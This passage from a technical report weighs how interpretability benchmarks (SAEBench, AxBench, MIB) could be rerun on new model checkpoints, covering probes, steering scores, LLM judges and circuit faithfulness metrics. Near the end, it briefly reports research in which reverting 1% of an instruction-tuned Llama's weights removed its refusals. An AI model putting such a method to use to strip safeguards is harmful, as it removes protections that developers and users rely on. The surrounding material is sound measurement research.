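The best candidate is sae-probes with $k = 5$. It has little reseed noise, it distinguished similar SAEs in Chanin's audit, and it needs no LLM judge. Its software can train probes directly on a model's activations, without an SAE, and a frozen report should include the scores of these direct probes. If the SAE and direct-probe scores both fall, the concepts are probably harder to read from the new checkpoint's activations. If only the SAE score falls, the SAE is the more likely cause. Direct probes may be the better measure of the model, since Kantamneni and colleagues found that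 they generally outperform probes on SAE latents.

Reconstruction metrics are also easy to keep the same across checkpoints. A report should give the increase in prediction error caused by the SAE rather than loss recovered, because loss recovered also depends on the model's own errors. These metrics measure how well an SAE fits a checkpoint, which is particularly useful when deciding whether to reuse an old SAE on a new checkpoint.

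RAVEL disentanglement is steady enough, and it is the only steady score that tests whether editing latents has the intended effect on the model's output. However, its prompts in SAEBench work only with Gemma-2-2B. Another developer would have to write a new set, use the same entities and templates for every checkpoint, and accept that some later checkpoints may not answer every prompt correctly. The average score for automated interpretation could be added to the list if the team controls the judge and the texts.

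Chanin's audit did not cover absorption or unlearning, so somebody would first have to measure the noise in those two metrics. Unlearning would also need a fixed set of questions that every checkpoint can answer. Chanin advises against using SCR and TPP even to compare SAEs on a single model, and they are even less suitable for comparing different models.

For all of these scores, a developer who refits SAEs should train several per checkpoint, with different seeds and matched L0, and use the spread in their scores to set the smallest difference that counts as reliable. Training five SAEs at one layer and one sparsity level would take about a day on a single H100 for a model the size of Gemma-2-2B.

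## What would AxBench scores say about a new checkpoint?

Most of AxBench works without a sparse autoencoder (SAE). It starts from a list of concepts described in words, so a developer could run it on a new checkpoint without the SAE training that SAEBench requires. Wu and colleagues use it to test both steering and detection, which means recognising a concept from a model's activations. Detection is scored with a fixed formula, but steering scores come from an LLM judge that OpenAI plans to shut down in January 2027.

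### The concepts and the texts

Wu and colleagues sampled 500 concepts for each of four layers from published descriptions of Gemma Scope latents. The layers were 10 and 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B, and 20 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B. For each concept, GPT-4o mini generated 72 training answers to ordinary instructions, with the concept worked into every one. The Gemma model itself generated another 72 answers with no special prompt, and all the concepts share these as negative examples.

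The test set also has harder negative examples. To make them, GPT-4o mini finds words related to the concept that have a second meaning, then writes answers that use the second meaning. For a concept about riverbanks, an answer might mention a savings bank.

GPT-4o mini writes the positive examples and Gemma writes the ordinary negatives, so a detector can do well partly by recognising which model wrote a text. The hard negatives limit this because GPT-4o mini writes those too. If each new checkpoint wrote its own ordinary negatives, and a later one wrote more like GPT-4o mini, detection would get harder even if that checkpoint represented the concepts just as clearly. This is another reason to reuse the original Gemma answers for every checkpoint.

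### Detection scores are close to the ceiling

A detector gives every token a score, usually the dot product of the token's activation with a direction for the concept. AxBench keeps the highest token score in each text and computes the AUROC from those scores. Difference-in-means uses the difference between two averages as its direction, as in the Golden Gate Bridge example. ReFT-r1, a method that Wu and colleagues introduced, learns a single direction for both detection and steering. The SAE entry uses the latent whose description supplied the concept. In the prompting entry, GPT-4o mini rates the text, so that row does not measure Gemma.

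| Detection method (AUROC) | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means | 0.948 | 0.946 | 0.955 | 0.921 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.952 | 0.965 | 0.966 | 0.869 |
| Prompting GPT-4o mini | 0.910 | 0.921 | 0.940 | 0.943 |
| Word counts only | 0.909 | 0.931 | 0.904 | 0.912 |
| SAE, latent chosen with labelled texts | 0.924 | 0.911 | 0.924 | 0.907 |
| SAE, latent chosen by its description | 0.735 | 0.755 | 0.631 | 0.659 |

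Difference-in-means scores only 0.009 to 0.051 higher than the word-count classifier, which doesn't use the model's internals. As with SAEBench's probes on a random model, most of the information a detector needs is in the words of the text.

The last two rows use the same SAEs. Using labelled texts instead of latent descriptions to choose the latent raised the score on layer 20 of the 2B model from 0.755 to 0.911. The SAE had a latent that tracked the concept well, but it was often not the one with the matching description.

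### How the steering score works

In the steering test, the model answers ten instructions per concept while a method pushes it towards the concept. GPT-4o mini then rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it includes the concept ($c$), how well it addresses the instruction ($i$) and how fluent it is ($f$). The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

$$s = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

If any rating is zero, the score is zero. AxBench tries several steering strengths, picks the one that scores best on five of the instructions, and reports its score on the other five.

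In one example from *Steering LLMs?*, a model steered towards alcohol was asked how to say "good evening" in French. It answered "Bonsoir" and added a warning about excessive drinking. The ratings were 2 for concept, 2 for instruction and 1 for fluency, so the score, which is their harmonic mean, was $3/(0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5$. In another example, the model was steered towards China and asked what to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, and it wrote a guide to Beijing. The ratings were 2 for concept, 0 for instruction and 1 for fluency, so the score was 0, although an ordinary average would be 1.

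A third answer, steered towards equipment, gave sensible holiday tips but earned a 0 for concept, so its combined score was also 0. The combined score doesn't distinguish this failure, where steering had too little effect, from the Beijing answer, where steering overwhelmed the question.

With this formula, some small drops in quality also lower the score much more than others. If an answer scores 2 for concept and instruction, its overall score falls by 0.5 when fluency drops from 2 to 1, and by 1.5 when fluency drops from 1 to 0. A checkpoint that produces slightly more garbled answers could therefore have a much lower steering score.

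Wu and colleagues reported these averages, on a scale from 0 to 2:

| Steering method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.637 | 0.714 | not tested | not tested |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
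| SAE, latent chosen by its description | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |

For prompting, GPT-4o mini writes a prompt telling Gemma to include the concept. LoRA fine-tunes a model with little compute by training small added matrices and leaving the original weights unchanged. Difference-in-means was among the best methods for detecting concepts but steered poorly, so a direction that works for detecting a concept does not necessarily work for steering.

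The two prompting scores for the 2B model differ by 0.033, although prompting doesn't act on any particular layer. The model and method are the same in both columns, so the difference must come from the concept lists and random sampling. A developer who replaced the concept list between reports could see the score change by that much without changing the model.

### A different pipeline reversed the verdict on SAEs

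The original AxBench paper concluded that SAEs were not competitive, and its SAE scores on Gemma-2-9B were below 0.2. *Steering LLMs?*, a May 2026 reply by Jørgensen and Hansen, found that SAEs on that model could steer about as well as the original LoRA baseline, which had scored around 0.6.

Jørgensen and Hansen labelled latents with data instead of asking a language model to describe them. They ran posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums through the model, recorded how often each latent was active in each post, and matched latents to the tags users gave the posts, such as "baseball". They discarded tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents that seemed to have little effect on the model's output, and kept the 50 best matches. They chose a separate steering strength for each match, with 20 instructions instead of ten.

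As a check, they steered with 100 random latents, using the latents' original descriptions, and got scores close to those of Wu and colleagues, so the gain did not come from their evaluation code. Part of the gain came from choosing better latents, because the selected latents steered better than random ones even with their original descriptions.

The comparison with LoRA is still not like for like. Wu and colleagues fixed the concepts in advance, while the reply kept only the 50 best matches, which mostly excluded concepts that the SAE represents badly. The new concepts also seem easier, since prompting scores rose too and stayed above the SAE scores. And the two papers used different layers. The reply shows that some SAE latents steer well, but not that an SAE could match LoRA on the original 500 concepts.

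The SAE score roughly tripled on an unchanged model, so a developer who adopted the new pipeline between two releases could easily wrongly conclude that the model had become easier to steer. The pipeline also may not work on other models. When Jørgensen and Hansen tried it on Llama-3.1-8B with a different set of SAEs, they could not steer the model well. They do not establish whether the model, the SAEs or the settings caused this, and a low score on a new checkpoint could likewise come from any of the three.

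### Scores have kept rising on the same models

Fine-tuning has also improved on the original figures. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) trained a LoRA for each of 500 AxBench concepts on Gemma-2-2B, trying four learning rates and keeping the original judge and its prompts. The average score was 0.914, compared with about 0.64 in the original paper, where prompting scored 0.731. The paper used the steering score to choose which learning rate to report, which may have raised the result somewhat. Even so, the gain of 0.27 on the same model is nearly as large as the 0.34 that prompting gained at layer 20 when Wu and colleagues moved from the 2B model to the 9B one.

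Methods that act on activations have improved too. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) introduced RePS, which trains steering on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. RePS narrowed the gap with prompting on Gemma models of four sizes, including newer Gemma 3 models.

Published scores are hard to compare over time because researchers choose the steering strength differently. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) separates "fair" scores from "oracle" scores, which are higher because they use the test instructions to pick the best strength. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) reports scores at the strength with the best average over all concepts. A frozen benchmark would need a single rule for choosing the strength.

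Comparing the same concepts each time makes fairly small differences visible. In *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, LoRA beat another trained method, the shift adapter, by 0.047 (95% interval 0.021 to 0.072). The difference was between 0.04 and 0.06 on each of three seeds. This comparison used one model and one judge, so a difference between two checkpoints would probably be less certain.

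### What a higher steering score could mean

Suppose a new checkpoint scores 0.65 with ReFT-r1 where the old one scored 0.55. The direction may now have a stronger effect on what the model writes. But the new checkpoint may also just write better English or follow instructions more closely, which would raise its ratings even if the direction worked no better. The steering strengths could also matter. Jørgensen and Hansen tried fixed values from 100 to 575, and the same value has a weaker effect in a model whose activations are larger.

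Publishing the three ratings separately, as *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) does, would help distinguish these explanations. If only the concept rating rises, the direction probably has more effect, whereas if only fluency rises, the model is probably more robust to the disturbance.

Another approach is to count only answers of acceptable quality. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* tested this by requiring minimum ratings for fluency and instruction-following. When the minimum rose from 1.4 to 1.5, the measured average improvement from one steering method rose from 96% to 119%, because the stricter minimum removed concepts that the method handled badly. Counting those concepts as failures would avoid this problem.

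### Does the gap with prompting isolate anything?

A developer might hope to remove the effect of general ability by subtracting the white-box score from the prompting score. If a new checkpoint were simply more fluent, both scores would rise by the same amount, so a smaller gap would mean that the model had become easier to control through its internals.

The original results show why this doesn't work. Averaged over the two layers for each model, prompting rose from 0.715 on the 2B model to 1.074 on the 9B model, while ReFT-r1 fell from 0.571 to 0.516. The gap grew from 0.144 to 0.558, and almost nine tenths of that growth came from the higher prompting score. The main change was that the larger model followed prompts better, but the gap alone could suggest that it was much harder to steer. These two models differ more than most consecutive releases do, but developers usually want each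 release to follow instructions better, so the gap would tend to grow for the same reason.

Another problem is that the harmonic mean can change the gap between prompting and steering even when steering does the same damage. Suppose that steering always lowers fluency by one point compared with prompting, and that all other ratings are 2. If prompted answers get 2 for fluency, the gap in the overall score is $2 - 1.5 = 0.5$. If they get 1, the gap is $1.5 - 0 = 1.5$, which is three times as large.

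Subtracting one score from the other also combines the noise in both. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* found that steering vectors vary more between runs than prompting does, so most of that noise would come from the white-box method.

The gap is useful in practice because it shows how much control a developer would lose by steering activations instead of writing a prompt. A random direction of the same length would be a better comparison for measuring the model's internals. It disturbs the same activations without carrying the concept, so its fluency and instruction ratings would show how much interference in general degrades the checkpoint's output.

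### The judge will soon be unavailable

Wu and colleagues used the 18 July 2024 version of GPT-4o mini as the judge. OpenAI announced on 14 October 2026 that it would shut this version down on 14 January 2027, and recommends GPT-6 Luna as a replacement. Three other possible substitutes, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, will shut down the same day. Some developers may arrange dedicated access after that date, but a public benchmark cannot rely on it. SAEBench's automated interpretation test will also need a new judge.

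GPT-4o mini also writes AxBench's concept texts and steering prompts. A developer can store and reuse these, but still needs a working judge to score new answers.

GPT-4o mini was a mediocre judge, so there are good reasons to replace it anyway. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) describes the original check against people, in which five participants each rated 30 steered answers. The judge's ratings had a correlation of 0.58 with the participants' ratings, which had a correlation of 0.57 with each other. This suggests that the judge was as good as one more human rater, but also that people disagree a lot about these ratings. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compared many judges on three benchmarks using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. GPT-4o mini scored 0.396, 0.325 and 0.622, while the newer GPT-5.4 scored 0.457, 0.606 and 0.879.

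Jørgensen and Hansen also found clear mistakes by the judge. The model drew a house out of the word "hypertrophy", a term for muscle growth, when steered towards "training", and wrote a code comment in Spanish when steered towards Spain. The judge gave both answers 0 for concept. Each also had a 0 for fluency or instruction, so a fairer concept rating would not have changed their overall scores. But an answer steered towards "cavalry", in which the model brought a horse into a sentence about a chicken, earned 1 for fluency, 1 for instruction and 0 for concept. A judge that gave it 1 for concept would raise its overall score from 0 to 1 without any change in the model.

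A new judge may be stricter or more lenient than the old one. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had older and newer versions of three open models judge the same machine-learning research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about 0.3 standard deviations. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on a small constructed set, but the difference mostly disappeared on a larger set.

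The change from Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 was worse. Version 3.2 gave a single score to 93% of the proposals, and 59% of the top-ranked group changed. It still wrote a specific assessment of each proposal, but its scores no longer separated good proposals from bad. AxBench ratings have only three levels, so if a judge nearly always gave a 1, the ratings would barely distinguish one result from another.

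A simple correction may not be enough to convert old scores into new ones. Zhang and Yang tried a single rule that preserved the order of the scores. It fixed the average but explained less than 8% of the variation between individual proposals. If a new judge ranks answers differently from the old one, the old answers need new ratings.

Their results concern research proposals, so these shifts may differ in size for steered text. But two studies of other tasks found similar problems with absolute scores, which are the scores that matter for tracking a checkpoint. *FORCE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents in finance, concluded that absolute scores from different judges are not comparable, although the judges ranked answers very similarly on one measure of accuracy. In *Omni-Persona* (2026), a new judge gave most models lower scores on questions that had an answer, but the overall ranking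 changed little.

A replacement judge may also refuse to grade some text. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) asked a judge to identify AxBench concepts from sets of generated texts. With Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge, a content filter blocked 66% of the sets from one method. The researchers switched to GPT-5.6 Sol, which blocked none. If a benchmark left blocked text out of its average, its score would depend on the filter.

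The best way to change judges is to have the old and new ones rate the same stored answers. Zhang and Yang suggest using about 200 ratings of reference examples to check, in order, whether the new judge still separates good work from bad, whether it ranks the examples as before, and whether its average rating has shifted. AxBench would need this check for each of its three ratings. Anyone who wants to compare a new judge with GPT-4o mini should collect GPT-4o mini's ratings before 14 January.

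Using a judge with downloadable weights would avoid another forced change of judge, but it wouldn't remove all noise. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, ran a fixed version of GPT-4.1 twice on the same 500 pairs of answers, with its randomness setting at zero. The total score changed by about one point, but the outcome changed on 21.2% of the prompts. AxBench averages over 500 concepts should therefore be much steadier than scores for individual concepts, which are each based on five test answers.

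### Detection is easier to freeze than steering

A frozen detection test would consist of stored texts, labels and a rule for choosing the layer. It needs no judge and no text generated by the new checkpoint, so better writing or instruction-following cannot raise the score directly. Difference-in-means is the most convenient detector because it only computes averages and uses no random seed. Refitting it on the same checkpoint therefore gives the same direction and practically the same score.

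The weakness of AxBench's concept detection test is that scores have little room to improve. The word-count score doesn't change unless the texts do, and a report should print it beside each result as a floor. Scoring the hard negatives separately would probably help, since those texts use words related to the concept and come from the same writer as the positive examples.

A steering test can also be frozen, but it needs more upkeep. The developer would have to store the concepts, instructions and prompts, set steering strengths relative to the size of each checkpoint's activations, and keep every answer so that a later judge could rate it again. The reply's 20 strengths and 20 instructions produce 400 answers per concept, so 500 concepts with three ratings per answer would require 600,000 ratings for every checkpoint. Steering is still worth testing because detection cannot show whether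 changing an activation would change the model's behavior. A smaller steering test, with fewer concepts and the three ratings reported separately, could accompany the full detection test.

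## Can the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark be rerun on newer models?

MIB tests how well researchers can find the parts of a model that carry out a task. In the circuit localization track, they look for the components and connections that matter. In the causal variable localization track, they look for where the model stores one intermediate result, such as the carried digit in an addition. Every prompt has a known correct output, so neither track needs an LLM judge. This makes MIB easier to keep unchanged between runs than AxBench's steering test, but it can only be used on checkpoints that already solve its tasks.

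### Four tasks and five models

Both tracks use the same four tasks:

- Indirect object identification (IOI): the model completes sentences such as "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a ball to". The right answer is "Anna".
- Arithmetic: the model adds or subtracts numbers of up to two digits.
- Multiple-choice question answering (MCQA): the model picks an object's colour from four options, after the prompt has already stated the colour.
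- The AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC): the model answers school science questions, which come in an Easy and a Challenge set.

The causal variable track adds facts about cities from RAVEL, which SAEBench also uses.

Four of the models are ordinary language models: Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B, Qwen-2.5-0.5B and GPT-2 small. The fifth has only six layers, and Mueller and colleagues trained it to solve IOI with a circuit they had chosen beforehand. Because researchers know which connections are right in this model, they can check whether a method finds them.

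### How a circuit gets its score

Each prompt comes with a counterfactual input, a similar prompt that differs in some detail. For the IOI sentence above, the second "Tom" becomes "Bob", so the sentence no longer indicates that "Anna" comes next. Activation patching runs the model on the original prompt but gives some components the activations they had on the counterfactual input. To score a circuit, the benchmark patches everything outside it. If the model still gives "Anna" a clearly higher probability than "Tom", the circuit contains what the model needs to choose between them.

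The benchmark measures this preference as a logit difference, $m$. A logit is the raw score that a model gives a possible next token, and $m$ is the right answer's logit minus the wrong answer's. The faithfulness of a circuit $C$ is

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $N$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component patched. A faithfulness of 0 means that the circuit recovers none of the preference, and 1 means that it prefers the right answer as strongly as the full model does.

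Most methods rank a model's edges, which are the connections between its components, so researchers can cut a circuit of any size from one ranking. The benchmark tests ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the edges, and summarises the results in two ways:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

Here $k$ is the share of edges in the circuit. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, so 0 is best.

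Suppose that $m(N) = 4$ and $m(\varnothing) = 0$ for an old checkpoint. If a circuit with 10% of the edges has a logit difference of 3, its faithfulness is 0.75. A circuit with 20% of the edges might have a logit difference of 5 and a faithfulness of 1.25. Faithfulness can exceed 1 when patching switches off components that favoured the wrong answer. The table compares this checkpoint with a new one, using hypothetical values and only five circuit sizes.

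| Share of edges | 0% | 10% | 20% | 50% | 100% | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old checkpoint | 0 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.10 | 1.00 | 1.015 | 0.165 |
| New checkpoint | 0 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.925 | 0.075 |

Each area is a sum of strips. For example, the strip between 10% and 20% adds $0.1 \times (0.75 + 1.25)/2 = 0.1$ to the old checkpoint's CPR. The new checkpoint has a lower CPR, although its circuits match the full model more closely. More than half of the old checkpoint's CPR (0.525 of 1.015) comes from circuits that contain at least half of the model's edges and so hardly localise anything.

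### Which methods find the best circuits

The most direct method patches one edge at a time and records how much $m$ changes, but this takes a separate run for every edge. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all of these effects at once. For an edge from component $u$ to component $v$, the estimate is

$$(a_u - a_u')\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_v}$$

where $a_u$ and $a_u'$ are the outputs of $u$ on the original and counterfactual inputs, and the derivative says how sensitive $m$ is to the input of $v$. EAP-IG improves the estimate by averaging the derivative over several points between the two inputs. One version moves between the two prompts' embeddings, and another between their activations at each layer. Mask optimisation instead learns which edges to keep, with a penalty for keeping many.

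The table shows some of the CMD scores that Mueller and colleagues report. The last column gives the AUROC (higher is better) for distinguishing the true edges from the others in the model with a known circuit.

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 | IOI, Qwen | MCQA, Qwen | Known circuit (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching, one edge at a time | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
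| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.81 |
| Mask optimisation | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.74 |

EAP-IG on inputs did best on average over both CPR and CMD. Exact patching did surprisingly badly on Qwen. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they gave it too few examples because it is slow, and that testing each edge alone may not predict what happens when many change together. The choice of method matters when tracking checkpoints, since CMD for Qwen on one task ranged from 0.01 to 0.49 across methods.

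### How the causal variable track works

The second track starts from a hypothesis about the steps a model takes, such as computing a carried digit when it adds. In 28 + 35, the ones digits add to 13, so the carry is 1 and the answer is 63. In 41 + 52, the carry is 0. Replacing only the carry in the first sum with the carry from the second should change the first answer to 53.

An interchange intervention makes this replacement inside the language model. The researcher proposes a location for the carry, runs the model on 28 + 35, and inserts the values that this location had when the model ran on 41 + 52. The score is the percentage of cases where the model gives the answer the hypothesis predicts.

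Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the location from examples. It looks for a few perpendicular directions in the activation, which form the columns of a matrix $U$, and replaces only the part of the activation along them:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{base}} + UU^\top (h_{\text{other}} - h_{\text{base}})$$

Training adjusts $U$ so that these replacements produce the predicted answers as often as possible. The main alternative learns a mask that selects some of the activation's ordinary dimensions or some SAE latents. The simplest baseline replaces the whole activation. The table gives scores averaged over layers, in percent.

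| Method | MCQA answer position, Gemma | RAVEL continent, Gemma | Carry, Gemma | Carry, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 77 | 75 | 31 | 54 |
| Mask over ordinary dimensions | 63 | 66 | 33 | 47 |
| Mask over SAE latents | 51 | 64 | 32 | 38 |
| Whole activation | 44 | 48 | 29 | 35 |

DAS, which trains its directions on the variable in question, usually performed best. SAE latents were generally no better than ordinary dimensions, and often worse. Mueller and colleagues note one exception, the continent variable in Gemma, where SAE latents scored slightly higher at the best layer (72% against 71%).

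For some variables, only the average score over layers is useful, because a high best-layer score is guaranteed. When the variable is the answer itself, replacing the whole activation at the last layer must succeed, since that activation determines the output. The best-layer score for this baseline on MCQA was 100% for both Gemma and Llama. But the average can fall just because a new checkpoint computes the answer in a later layer, so a report should give the score at each layer.

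### The 2025 shared task

The BlackboxNLP workshop on interpretability ran a competition, or shared task, using MIB in 2025 (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*). Three teams entered eight methods in the circuit track, and one team entered two in the causal variable track. The teams uploaded their circuits or learned directions, which the organisers scored on hidden test prompts.

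No method did best in every case. Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, averaged the edge scores from three versions of EAP and a mask method. This raised the average CPR from 1.59 to 1.83 across three model-task combinations, while the average CMD stayed at 0.03. Another team kept only edges whose effect had the same sign across different samples of the training prompts. Its CMD scores matched or slightly beat the baseline's on IOI, but its CMD on MCQA with Llama was worse, at 0.45 against 0.14 for EAP-IG on inputs.

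In the causal variable track, two extensions of DAS with non-linear functions made larger gains. On Llama, the simpler one raised the score for a city's country from 58% to 70% and for its language from 63% to 72%. Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible enough non-linear tool can find almost any variable, including one the model does not contain. A future increase in score could therefore come from a more flexible tool.

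Mondorf and colleagues could not exactly reproduce the published baselines on the public test set, even though the models, data and code were public. Anyone who wants to compare scores over several years should rerun the old baseline each time they report new scores.

### A score of 5.6 on unchanged models

The largest gain came in September 2026, when *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) introduced MAttr, a method that trains one ranking of a model's components to work at every circuit size. MAttr scored an average of 5.6 on MIB's hidden test set, where the runner-up had 1.95. The gain came from the method, since the models had not changed. The same was true of the SAE steering scores on AxBench.

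The meaning of 5.6 is also unclear. A circuit that matched the full model at every size would have a CPR of 1. MAttr trains its ranking to maximize the logit difference, so its circuits can prefer the right answer far more strongly than the model does. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) found that most of the CPR advantage of the component-level circuits released by Arora and colleagues came from this overshoot. The circuits' average CMD over twelve combinations of model and task was about 0.92 (the values of $1 - \text{CMD}$ added up to 1.0), compared with about 0.7 for random rankings of edges in the original paper and about 0.24 for Vaidyanathan and colleagues' own method.

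Arora and colleagues identify two flaws in CPR, overshoot and the weight it gives to large circuits. A random ranking scores about 0.25 only because its faithfulness rises from 0 to 1 as the circuit grows from half of the model to all of it. They propose a measure called compactness, which measures how often the circuit still ranks the right answer higher, so it cannot exceed 1. It also averages over the logarithm of circuit size, so the step from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the step from 10% to 100%. Because compactness is based on accuracy, it misses effects too small to change the answer, which a logit difference can detect.

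Vaidyanathan and colleagues similarly propose a score that caps faithfulness at 1. They compare two faithfulness curves from Qwen3-1.7B on a grammar task. One rises early, while the other stays at zero until the circuit has about 1% of the components and then overshoots 1. The late curve does better on both CPR and CMD, but the early one does better on the new score (0.76 against 0.59). The choice of score can therefore determine whether a checkpoint appears to have improved.

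### Criticism of faithfulness itself

Other objections apply to every summary of the faithfulness curve. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites earlier work in which small changes to the patching procedure strongly affected faithfulness.

The CircuitKIT software toolkit scores circuits on six criteria because its paper, *CircuitKIT* (2026), takes it as established that a single faithfulness measure can even reverse the ranking of methods. MIB addresses this problem by fixing one procedure and one counterfactual per prompt, which makes its scores repeatable but specific to that procedure.

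The worse of two circuits can also have the higher faithfulness score. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared circuits of the same size from the same discovery method. In one setting, when faithfulness scores ranked a pair wrongly, choosing the higher-scoring circuit lowered performance on new prompts by an average of 11.75 percentage points.

Small changes to a task can also change a circuit's score. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) used EAP to find a GPT-2 circuit on ordinary two-person IOI sentences. The circuit's faithfulness was 0.07 on those sentences, −0.41 on a version with filler and −0.62 on a version with a third person. A good score on MIB's templates may therefore be weak evidence of a good score on other sentences that need the same skill.

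Activation patching also misses any component whose activation is the same for both prompts in a pair, as *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) points out. For example, a component that recognises the question format could be essential to MCQA, but patching it would change nothing if both prompts use that format.

A circuit can be enough for a task without being necessary. In GPT-2, some attention heads (components that move information between tokens) copy the right name in IOI, but when researchers disable those heads, backup heads take over. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore also patch the circuit itself and measure how much of the preference disappears. They then subtract the average damage to other tasks. On Qwen3-1.7B, one version of EAP-IG matched the best methods on the first measure for four of five tasks, but the damage to other tasks was larger on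 three because its circuits included components that many tasks share.

### What a new checkpoint must be able to do

A circuit for a task means little if the model cannot do the task. Mueller and colleagues therefore focus on model-task pairs where the model is right at least 75% of the time, as does the shared task. GPT-2 answers 6% of the MCQA questions correctly, so it is included only for IOI. Whether a model meets the threshold also depends on how researchers measure accuracy. Llama gets 71% on IOI when it can write any word, but 100% when it only has to choose between the two names.

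Newer models will usually pass this test, but the set of prompts can still change. The causal variable track drops every prompt that the model gets wrong, so a better checkpoint is scored on additional and probably harder prompts. Its score could fall even if its internals were just as easy to interpret. A fair comparison would use only the prompts that both checkpoints answer correctly.

A new tokenizer can also make the data unusable. MIB's IOI names are single tokens in all of its models, and its circuit track leaves out arithmetic for Gemma and Qwen because they split numbers into digits. This splitting probably also explains part of the carry result, where Gemma's scores were at chance. Mueller and colleagues add that these models may have no carry variable. If a new checkpoint adds numbers in some other way, a low score means the carry hypothesis is wrong for that checkpoint, and another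 hypothesis might describe it well.

Reasoning models are harder to test because MIB's circuit track scores the next token after the prompt. A model that normally writes out its reasoning first would have to answer immediately, and might use different components than usual.

Part of Arora and colleagues' work suggests a way to study longer answers. They compared Llama-3.1-8B with its instruction-tuned version and trained MAttr to rank the weight changes by their effect on refusals, as graded by a judge. Returning 1% of the weights to their pre-tuning values removed refusals while keeping the model's other abilities. This method locates a change between two checkpoints without scoring each one separately, but it again requires a stable judge.

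### Cost and new architectures

The computing time and memory needed depend heavily on the method. Mueller and colleagues left out any method that took more than a week, which ruled out exact edge patching on the larger models. Their mask method did not fit on a GPU with 80 GB of memory for those models. EAP-IG on inputs needs only a handful of passes per prompt, however many edges there are. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that patching every attention head in Llama-3.1-8B separately took 97 minutes on the slowest task, while training their method took 14 to 16 minutes.

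Researchers have applied such methods to models outside MIB's original set. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) used MIB's prompts and both of its summary scores on Llama-3.2-1B and OPT-1.3B. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) ran EAP-IG on Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B. All four are small, and their layers are built much like those of MIB's models.

A checkpoint with a different architecture needs new hooks, which are code that reads and replaces activations at chosen points. Somebody also has to decide what counts as a component. If a layer sends each token to a few of many specialised subnetworks, the benchmark could treat the whole layer or each subnetwork as a component. This choice changes the score because circuit size is a percentage of all edges, so comparisons are safest between releases with the same architecture.

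### What a lower score could mean

If the CMD of EAP-IG's circuits rises from 0.05 to 0.20 after a release, EAP-IG may suit the new checkpoint less well. Running a second method, such as mask optimisation, helps to check this. If mask optimisation still finds circuits with a CMD of 0.05, good circuits exist and EAP-IG has missed them.

If every method scores worse on the new checkpoint, the model may spread the task over more components. The faithfulness curve would then reach 1 at a larger circuit size, such as 20% of the edges instead of 5%. More backup components could have a similar effect, and patching the circuit itself would help reveal them.

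The model's confidence also affects the score. If a circuit's logit difference is one higher than the full model's, its faithfulness is 1.25 when the full model's difference is 4 and 1.5 when it is 2. A report should therefore include the raw logit differences.

Even a clear decline would not show that the model has become harder to understand, because a task could involve more components that are each easy to interpret. A circuit shows where a computation happens, but researchers still have to work out what each part does. The causal variable track comes closer to measuring understanding because it tests a specific claim about what a location represents, but it only covers claims that somebody has already thought of.

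### How steady the circuits and scores are

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested how much circuits change when the model stays the same. They drew 100 new samples from each set of prompts, repeated the circuit search on each sample, and compared the resulting circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number of distinct edges across both. The average was 0.561, which means that two circuits with 100 edges each would share about 72.

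Circuits varied more on Llama-3.2-1B than on the smaller GPT-2, so they may be less stable on larger checkpoints. Instruction tuning made little difference to their stability, which may therefore be similar across releases that share a base model.

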